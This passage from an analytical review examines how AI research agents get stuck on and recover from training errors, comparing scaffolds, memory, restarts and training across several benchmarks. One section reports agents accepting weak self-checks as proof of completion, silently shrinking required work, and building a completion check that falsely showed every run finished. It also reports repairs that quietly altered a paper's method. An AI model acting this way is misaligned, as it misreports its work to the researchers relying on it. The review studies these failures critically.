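The study is small, with two pilot runs, the two main runs, and a repeat of one project using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold. The repeat failed in much the same ways. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Most importantly, the obstacles are described as "frequent" but not counted. Resolving 50 errors at the first attempt is very different from resolving ten after 30 failed patches each, but with six days available, an agent would finish a paper either way.

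### Repairs that restart training but change the method

Other 2026 studies grade the finished work more closely and find that a script can run again without being correctly repaired. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ARE-bench*, built 75 tasks from real researchers' sessions with agents, including their unfinished files and failed attempts. In one task, the agent has to repair a broken training script for CylindFormer, which matches camera images to three-dimensional point clouds, and the repair has to follow the paper that describes the method.

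Two attempts got training going, with a non-zero loss and parameters that changed, but one met all 20 items on the checklist and the other met 16. The lower-scoring attempt had changed how the code calculates coordinates, which squashed some samples against the edge of the grid. It had also replaced the paper's distance measure with the squared distance and used a simpler test for whether image and point cloud overlap. In another attempt, a component kept the name of the paper's special convolution but processed each point without combining it with its neighbours. A benchmark that checked only for a falling loss could have passed all three.

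Lin and colleagues also compare stages of research. Averaged over seven models, agents fully passed the "data and environment" stage in 86.4% of the tasks that involved it and the "execution" stage in 57.4%. The first figure is weak evidence that agents now handle broken environments easily, because the stage includes ordinary data preparation and the benchmark's environments already contain the required packages. Stages with short checklists are also easier to pass, because a single missed item fails the whole stage. The environment stage has 45 items over 20 tasks, or 2.3 per task, and execution has 173 over 33, or 5.2. If all items in a stage were equally hard and independent of one another, agents would pass about 94% of environment items, 90% of execution items and 95% of coding items, so environment work would no longer be the easiest stage.

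A similar pattern appears outside machine learning. *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten combinations of model and scaffold on reproducing results from 93 papers in fields such as antenna design and chemistry, using specialised simulators. They averaged about 62% for running the simulations and 43% for validating the paper's claim with the output. In 304 attempts, the agent scored at least 80% on both building the simulation model and running it, but only 53 of these counted as full reproductions. Some attempts ended prematurely and left nothing to score, though *PaperBenchX* doesn't report how often this happened.

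Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, come closest to METR's kind of labelling. They gave nine agents 15 open research problems in the sciences and audited 64 trajectories by hand. In 58 they found lenient self-verification, meaning the agent accepted a weak check as proof that its work was complete. In 34, the agent recognised that it hadn't met a requirement and wrote this down instead of trying to fix it. In 21, the agent, without permission, replaced the required work with something smaller. A trajectory could have more than one label.

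One agent, using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, planned to test four methods at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then built its completion check from that script's list of runs, so the check showed 41 of 41 runs finished when four planned runs had never started. There was no crash or error message, so better debugging in the usual sense wouldn't have helped.

In preliminary experiments by Lee and colleagues, agents often ended their sessions without a complete submission, although they had no time limit. The researchers therefore restarted each agent until it judged its work complete, up to five times. Similarly, in MLE-bench in 2024, agents in two scaffolds sometimes quit within minutes. Neither study reports how many of these early exits followed an error that the agent couldn't fix.

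None of these 2026 studies reports how often agents crash, how many patches they try per crash or how often they give up on fixing one, and no such counts appear to exist for current models. Lee and colleagues' audit has no label for loops, but loops may still have occurred, because the team described behaviours that recurred rather than checking every run against a fixed list. Developers' own reports don't reliably fill the gap. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI promoted GPT-5.6 Sol as having saved researchers weeks by helping to train a smaller model, but that Sol's 81-page system card doesn't mention this work. The missing counts would be quite easy to produce, because Lee and colleagues have published their agents' trajectories.

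### Better repair, fewer errors or a different failure

If newer agents get stuck less, they may be repairing errors better or making fewer of them. Results at the end of a run don't show which. For example, an agent that meets four errors in a run and has an 80% chance of repairing each would get past all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Raising its repair rate to 95% would increase this to 81%. Cutting the number of errors from four to one would increase it to 80%, even if the repair rate stayed the same.

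The difference matters when the agent didn't cause the errors. If both improved agents start in an environment with four faults, the better debugger gets past all four 81% of the time, while the more careful coder does so 41% of the time, the same as before it improved. Writing the network correctly prevents many shape mismatches, but it doesn't help with a missing system directory on a rented machine.

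There is some evidence that newer models make fewer errors. Kwa and colleagues saw GPT-4o write a script by adding one line at a time through separate shell commands, while o1-preview consistently edited files without trouble on the same task. In MLAgentBench, GPT-4 mostly avoided the debugging problems that stopped Claude 1. The evidence that newer models are also better at repairing errors comes from Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents got past many obstacles that came from the environment rather than from their own code. This shows that current agents can repair such errors, but not how much they have improved, because no older model attempted the same two projects. A model trained to escape editing loops might also repeat itself less without being any better at finding the causes of errors.

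It is less clear that failure has moved from crashes to poor judgement. The rise in abandonment that METR reported is uncertain and concerns agents that submitted unchecked answers. The agents in the 2026 studies misjudged what would count as finished research, but nobody gave GPT-4 those tasks in 2023. Grading has also changed. MLAgentBench counted a run as a success if its score rose by enough, and no reviewer asked whether the idea was original or the comparison fair. Older agents might have failed such a review just as badly if they had got that far.

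Poor judgement may therefore be an old weakness that crashes used to hide. That would still be consistent with agents getting stuck less, because an agent has to finish a paper before anyone can reject it. But the fact that reviewers now complain about something else doesn't show that debugging is solved. The altered CylindFormer repair was a failure of both debugging and judgement, because the agent removed the error but misjudged what the repaired code had to preserve.

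One experiment could separate these explanations. To measure repair, researchers would give an old and a new model the same broken training scripts in the same scaffold, with equal numbers of shape, memory and dependency errors, and record every patch. They would also check the finished method to catch repairs that only get the code running. To measure how often each model introduces errors itself, they would then have both models write the same scripts from scratch and count the errors that appear.

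## Experiments that change tools, scaffolds or training

Comparing an old model with a new one doesn't show why one gets stuck less, because they differ in too many ways. A cleaner test keeps the model the same and changes one thing around it, such as the scaffold, the tools or how much history it receives. Few experiments change only one thing, though, and the main ones don't report separate repair rates for shape, memory and dependency errors.

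### How AIDE chooses what to fix

AIDE, the scaffold with the best results in MLE-bench, stores each version of a solution as a complete script in a tree, where each new script branches off the one it revises. After each run, a model reads the output and reports in a fixed format how the run went. Chan and colleagues always used GPT-4o for this step. They also changed AIDE to mark a script as buggy if it produces no prediction file, even if it didn't crash.

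AIDE's public code then chooses the next step by a simple rule:

1. If the tree has fewer than a set number of first drafts, AIDE prompts the model for a new one.
2. Otherwise it may debug, and a setting called the debugging probability determines how often it does so. It picks a random buggy script that nothing has revised yet, provided the chain of repairs behind it is within a maximum depth, and prompts the model to fix it.
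3. If it doesn't debug, it takes the working script with the best score and prompts the model to improve it.
4. If no script works yet, it prompts for another draft.

Chan and colleagues set AIDE's maximum debugging depth to 20 and its debugging probability to 1, so it debugs whenever it has a script it is allowed to debug. If the best script so far reaches 80% accuracy and the next improvement widens a layer and causes a shape mismatch, AIDE works on the mismatch, with each new patch revising the script left by the last failed one. After about 20 failures, it drops this branch and returns to the 80% script, which is still in the tree.

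The limit counts attempts, however long each one takes. Twenty attempts at a shape mismatch that appears after 30 seconds take ten minutes of running time. If a memory leak crashes the script after eight hours, three attempts use up the whole 24 hours, so AIDE never reaches its limit. A limit on time per error would treat the two cases more evenly. Chan and colleagues report results for only one depth, so we can't tell from their data whether a depth of 3 or 10 would have won more medals.

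### One model in three scaffolds

Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o in AIDE, in OpenHands and in MLAB, the agent from MLAgentBench. The last column, which divides medals by valid submissions, is not in their paper:

| Scaffold | Made a file | Valid file | Medal | Medals per valid file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 70.7% | 54.9% | 8.7% | 16% |
| OpenHands | 59.1% | 52.0% | 4.4% | 8% |
| MLAB | 65.6% | 44.3% | 0.8% | 2% |

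AIDE won twice as many medals as OpenHands but produced a valid file only slightly more often. If OpenHands had produced valid files as often as AIDE, with its own rate of medals per valid file unchanged, it would have won medals in 4.6% of attempts instead of 4.4%. So almost all of AIDE's lead comes from better solutions. Debugging may still have contributed, because an agent that can't fix its errors can still submit a valid file from a trivial model.

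The scaffolds differed in many ways besides their search method. AIDE was built for Kaggle and didn't let the agent quit early, so it may have suited the tasks better or worked for longer. MLAB often tried to read files thousands of lines long, which filled its context window.

The researchers also adjusted each scaffold differently. They rewrote AIDE's prompts to stress the prediction file and repaired several faults in MLAB, but left OpenHands' tools and behaviour unchanged. They gave MLAB full error messages, which ought to help with debugging, but they made this change together with others and published no results for the original MLAB, so its effect is unknown.

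### Letting the agent see its own crashes

In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) tested more directly what an agent gains from reacting to its errors. Their benchmark, AutoExperiment, uses the code of four published machine-learning papers. They remove one or more of 85 functions and give the agent the rest of the code, the text of the paper without its numerical results, and the commands that run the experiments. The agent has to write the missing code, run it and report results within 5% of those from the original code. It has up to 50 steps, 30 minutes and $1 of model calls.

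In a fixed version of the scaffold, a program looks up relevant passages and code, the model writes the missing function once, and the program runs it. In the flexible version, the model decides at every step whether to read, edit or run something, so it can respond to a crash. On tasks with one function missing, GPT-4o passed 8.3% in the fixed version and 35.3% in the flexible one. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, improved only from 27.8% to 33.3%.

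The gain for o3-mini may well be due to chance. All the percentages for the fixed version are multiples of 1/36, so Kim and colleagues probably ran it on 36 tasks instead of all 85. If so, o3-mini's gain is only two tasks. GPT-4o's gain is too large to explain that way.

The agents' first attempt crashed 69.4% of the time. Kim and colleagues report that 29.1% of runs then recovered to a working state and 18.6% ended with correct code, but it isn't clear whether these are shares of all runs or only of those that crashed. The recovery rate among crashed runs is 42% under the first reading and 29% under the second, and correct repairs make up 18.6% or 12.9% of all runs, respectively. Assuming the figures describe GPT-4o, debugging would account for between half and two-thirds of the 27-point gain. The rest could come from how the agent finds information, because the flexible version also lets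 it choose which files to read.

On either reading, more than a third of the runs that recovered produced code that worked but gave the wrong results.

In one printed run, GPT-4o reacted quickly to an informative error. It had written a loss function that combined a tensor on the GPU with one in main memory, and PyTorch stopped and reported tensors on two devices. The agent correctly named the cause, and its next edit moved one tensor to the other's device. This was much easier than finding the origin of a wrong shape, because the message gave the cause and the traceback ended at the faulty line.

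Having the model think for longer before it writes anything is another way to avoid crashes. Kim and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in the fixed version. o3-mini passed 8.3% of the tasks with no reasoning, peaked at 27.8% with 8,192 tokens, and dropped to 25.0% with twice as many. Two-thirds of its attempts still crashed, and it couldn't repair them in this version. In the flexible version, giving an agent more steps raised its pass rate to about 39%. A longer chain of reasoning may build on wrong assumptions that the agent would discover by running the code.

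AutoExperiment also varies how much code the agent has to write. With two functions missing instead of one, the pass rate of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 36.5% to 9.6%, and GPT-4o's from 35.3% to 8.5%. If the two functions were equally hard and independent, we would expect about 13% and 12%, so most of the fall can be explained by the agent having to get two functions right instead of one. This fits with Claude 1 getting stuck after oversized edits, although the agents in AutoExperiment were free to write and test one function at a time.

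### Fresh starts

An agent that has failed repeatedly has some reason to doubt its diagnosis, and starting again is one way to get a new one. On MLE-bench, GPT-4o with the AIDE scaffold won medals in 8.7% of competitions when given one 24-hour attempt. The figure was 11.8% with one 100-hour attempt and ten times as many scripts allowed. With six separate 24-hour attempts, it won a medal in at least one attempt in 17.0% of competitions.

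Restarting scored higher here, but it also had more time, since six attempts take 144 hours in total rather than 100. Each extra attempt adds less than the one before, so the result for four attempts must lie on or above a straight line between the results for one and six. That means four attempts, or 96 hours, reach at least 13.7%. This lower bound is only about two points above the 100-hour result of 11.8%. Chan and colleagues repeated most of their experiments three times, with standard errors of up to two points. If the 100-hour result is as uncertain, chance could explain a gap of that size.

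A second problem is that the figure for several attempts comes from counting a competition as a success if any attempt earned a medal on the hidden test data. In real use, an agent would have to pick one attempt without seeing those scores, as the 100-hour agent had to. AIDE isn't very good at picking, and its number of medals sometimes fell during the long run because it replaced a better script with a worse one.

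On AutoExperiment, GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the tasks with one attempt and 48.2% when the best of five counted. Kim and colleagues also had the model compare its own five solutions and choose one, which helped somewhat but still fell significantly short of always choosing the best. An agent that restarts therefore needs a reliable way to compare its attempts, such as a score on validation data that none of them trained on.

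Restarts also help with only some tasks. If every GPT-4o attempt on MLE-bench had an independent 8.7% chance of a medal, six attempts would win at least one medal in 42% of competitions. The actual figure was 17.0%, so GPT-4o can sometimes win medals in some competitions, but most are beyond it however often it tries.

This is also not quite a comparison between restarting and persisting, because a single AIDE run already contains several drafts and drops a branch after enough failed repairs. The 100-hour agent may have spent its extra time improving scripts that already worked rather than fixing crashes. A fair test would compare one 96-hour run with four 24-hour runs, have the agent choose its submission in both cases, and record how many hours it spent on unresolved errors.

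Cai and Behl (2026), in *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling*, built the same choice into a system that writes practice tasks for agents. If a new task fails to run, the system chooses at random, with a set probability, whether to send the error back to the model for repair or discard the code and generate it again. It drops the task if it still fails after a maximum number of rounds. Mixing repairs and restarts is sensible when nobody knows which works better, but Cai and Behl didn't test other settings. They also note that they didn't measure how much the repair loop contributed.

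For dependency errors, a new attempt should also start in a clean environment. If a scaffold clears the agent's history but keeps the environment, any damage from the earlier attempt remains, and the new agent has no record of it.

### What the agent remembers

An agent that forgets its failed patches is likely to repeat them, but remembering everything also has a drawback. In the first version of MLAgentBench, Huang and colleagues compared an agent that had a research log with one that didn't. After each step, the scaffold added a summary of the model's reply and the result to the log, then retrieved relevant passages for later prompts.

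On the three simplest tasks, including CIFAR-10, the agent without a log did better than the agent with one. On CIFAR-10, Claude 1 without the log could even beat GPT-4 with it. Huang and colleagues suggest that too much history distracts the agent when small local changes are enough. They also observed that agents with the log tended to attempt bigger changes and then got stuck debugging them. On harder tasks the log generally seemed to help, but Claude 1's success rates there were often close to zero, so small differences are hard to interpret.

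The agent without a log still had a record of earlier steps, because its prompt made it copy its research plan into each reply and add the results so far. In the printed CIFAR-10 run, the plan included the result that a higher learning rate had lowered the accuracy. The experiment therefore compares a short record that the agent rewrites at each step with the same record plus passages from a longer log.

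Kim and colleagues tested more combinations. They used three styles of prompt. ReAct asks only for a thought and an action, whereas MLAgentBench's prompt also asks for the plan and a reflection on the last result. Planning-Only asks for a step-by-step plan, its current status and the next action. The figures are pass rates on AutoExperiment:

| Prompt and model | Full history | Last five steps | Last five steps plus summary | Last step only |
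|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, GPT-4o | 38.9% | 32.4% | 27.0% | 27.0% |
| ReAct, GPT-4o-mini | 24.3% | 21.6% | 29.7% | 18.9% |
| MLAgentBench, GPT-4o | 29.7% | 24.3% | 29.7% | 32.4% |
| MLAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini | 8.1% | 13.5% | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Planning-Only, GPT-4o | 18.9% | 18.9% | 18.9% | 16.2% |
| Planning-Only, GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 21.6% | 24.3% | 27.0% |

Both models did best with MLAgentBench's prompt when they saw only the last step, but with ReAct they did worst or joint worst that way. A likely reason is that the last reply to MLAgentBench's prompt already contains the whole plan. The full history adds dozens of old copies of that plan, which may be especially hard for a small model such as GPT-4o-mini to handle. Planning-Only replies also contain a plan, but their results fit this explanation only in part, because seeing just the last step was best for GPT-4o-mini but slightly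 worse than the alternatives for GPT-4o.

This pattern is plausible but not established. Judging by the percentages, each combination was probably tested on about 37 tasks, so one task changes the score by almost three percentage points. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between ReAct with the full history and ReAct with the last five steps (p = 0.243). The best and worst combinations did differ significantly, but they also used different models and prompts.

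A scaffold can drop old tracebacks and keep a short record of each patch and its result. Twenty tracebacks of 2,000 tokens each take up 40,000 tokens. A line such as "halved the batch, same error, first number in the shape halved too" takes about 15 and contains what the agent needs to avoid repeating the patch. But a short record can also preserve a mistake. If the line reads "GPU driver is faulty", the agent may believe it long after the evidence has left its context window. It is safer to record what the agent changed and observed, and to mark any diagnosis as a guess.

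How much history an agent needs probably also depends on the error, though no experiment has compared shape mismatches with dependency conflicts in this respect. For a shape mismatch, the current script and one run with printed shapes are usually enough, because they show the program's state. For a dependency conflict, the agent needs to know which packages it has installed and in what order. DS-STAR's debugging prompt would omit this history because it includes only the code and a shortened error report.

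### Documentation, debuggers and prepared environments

Kim and colleagues ran a controlled test of access to documentation, which in their benchmark means the text of the paper. With one function missing, GPT-4o passed 35.3% of the tasks with the paper and 34.1% without it, a difference of one task. The agent could often work out what the function should do from the surrounding code. The paper mattered more as more functions were missing, and with four missing, the agent failed every task without it. Picking out the relevant passages by hand did not significantly improve the results further.

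Access to the surrounding code seems to matter more. With no retrieval of other code, the pass rate was 13.9%. A tool that searched for similar pieces of code raised it to 41.7%, the best result among the methods Kim and colleagues compared. The next best method reached 36.1%. They call the difference significant, but if there were 36 tasks, it amounts to two tasks.

This suggests that information helps an agent when the agent doesn't already have it in another form. An agent that hits a shape mismatch in a codebase it didn't write may gain a lot from finding where an earlier function sets the shape. Looking up the manual page for matrix multiplication would be less useful, because the error message already gives both shapes.

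There is less evidence that interactive debuggers help. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet run with 29 debugger interactions on an astropy bug shows that access to a debugger isn't enough, but one run can't measure the average effect. A debugger may also be unsuited to some errors in training code. It can show the shape of a tensor just before a crash, but it can't attach to a process that Linux has already killed, and it won't show which package command broke an import.

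Encouraging the agent to stop and think can also go wrong. In MLAgentBench, the agent could choose an action called Reflection, which had a second model read the research log and answer a question about it. Huang and colleagues report that this sometimes helped the agent return to the larger problem, but at other times the agent kept reflecting and did nothing else.

Researchers usually set up the environment before an experiment begins. Kim and colleagues prepared a working environment for each paper and never saw an agent try to install a package. Preparing environments in advance makes results easier to reproduce, but it also means the benchmark can't show whether an automatic set-up tool would prevent dependency errors. To find out, researchers could give agents the same repositories with and without prepared environments and compare the time to the first working run.

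Neither Chan and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues test a memory profiler, which records how much memory each part of a program uses. MLE-bench's prompts described the agents' hardware, but the agents still overloaded it. A number may be more useful to the agent if it appears with every crash instead of only at the start. For example, a scaffold could add the peak memory use and the exit code to the output of each run, which would let the agent recognise a process killed for lack of main memory.

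### Training on successful runs

Cai and Behl's method, ML-AutoResearch, changes the model itself. GPT-5 proposed 1,000 machine-learning topics, which their system turned into 555 tasks with starter code that ran. GPT-5 then attempted the tasks many times, producing about 34,000 trajectories. Cai and Behl kept about 17,000 good ones and trained three open-weight Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, to imitate them.

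Runs that stay stuck in a debugging loop never produce a good submission, so the filter removes this kind of thrashing from the training data. It can keep runs in which GPT-5's code crashed but the model found the cause and finished the task. Cai and Behl also found that training on complete trajectories worked better than training on a larger set in which they had cut the long ones short, possibly because a cut trajectory may include the crash but not the repair.

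Cai and Behl tested the models on MLGym, a benchmark of 13 tasks such as image classification, language modelling and simple games. The agent gets 50 rounds to improve on a working baseline. They sorted the failures into six categories. Before training, most failures were editing loops, in which the agent kept making ineffective changes until it reached its limit. After training, the models escaped these loops, and the most common failure was a submission in the wrong format. Unrepaired crashes were a small share of failures and became rarer still in the trained 14B model.

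Counts of valid runs give an idea of the size of the change. Each model attempted the 13 tasks three times:

| Model | Valid runs before training | After training on GPT-5's trajectories | After training on Qwen3-32B's trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21 of 39 | 38 of 39 | 23 of 39 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29 of 39 | 38 of 39 | 32 of 39 |

Invalid runs almost disappeared with GPT-5 as the teacher, but changed little with the weaker Qwen3-32B on the same tasks. GPT-5 may have shown the models better ways to recover from errors, but it also supplied about eight times as many trajectories, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. If only one run in 39 is invalid, as the table shows, then the new failure type, "mostly format errors", describes very few runs, unless a format error can occur in a run that counts as valid.

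An editing loop differs slightly from repeated failure to fix a crash, because the agent may be making useless changes to code that runs. Cai and Behl put unrepaired runtime errors in a separate category. They don't report how many patches the trained models needed per error, so the models may have learned to change their approach after a few failures without getting better at diagnosing errors.

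The models could also have improved because they became familiar with the format. The training tasks use the same commands and the same cycle of reasoning and action as MLGym, and familiarity with these should by itself prevent many failed steps. But the models also improved on MLAgentBench, which has different code and scoring, so familiarity is less likely to be the whole explanation. The 14B model's average score there rose from 0.126 to 0.420, on a scale that adjusts for the different tasks. However, the results varied widely. The trained 8B model scored 0.425, 0.219 and zero in its three rounds of testing.

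Some of the MLGym scores are hard to believe. On CIFAR-10, the trained 8B and 14B models each had two valid runs out of three and an average accuracy of 0.667, with the invalid run counted as zero. Both valid runs must therefore have scored essentially 100%, which even well-trained networks don't reach on this dataset. Leaked test labels or a scoring error are more likely explanations than excellent training. This doesn't invalidate the finding about loops, but a valid run doesn't prove that the agent built a working model.

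A model trained by imitation also sees only the teacher's solutions, so it never learns from its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, and training makes its more successful behaviour more likely. This is very slow for machine-learning code, because every attempt has to train something. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report an average of nearly 200 seconds per execution on standard tasks in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*. At that rate, eight attempts at one task with 20 executions each add up to almost nine hours of execution.

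Their solution, SandMLE, generates artificial tasks with only 50 to 200 training examples, which cuts an execution to less than 15 seconds and the nine hours to 40 minutes or less. The tasks also have several score thresholds, so the model can earn a reward for partial success. On MLE-bench-lite, a smaller version of MLE-bench, Qwen3 models trained this way won between 20.3% and 66.9% more medals than models trained by imitation. These gains are relative, so a rise from medals in 10% of competitions to 12% would count as a 20% gain. The models also did better in scaffolds they hadn't trained in, so they learned more than how to work in one scaffold.

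Faster feedback could make models better at debugging, since they see the results of many more patches. But Zhou and colleagues measure medals, and a model can win more of them by choosing better methods, without fixing any more errors. The small datasets that make this practice feasible also remove many of the memory errors that take agents the most time. A shape mismatch looks the same with 100 examples as with a million, so practice at fixing it should carry over well. But a script that loads a whole dataset into main memory will run without trouble on 200 examples, and a slow leak won't crash a run that ends after 15 seconds.
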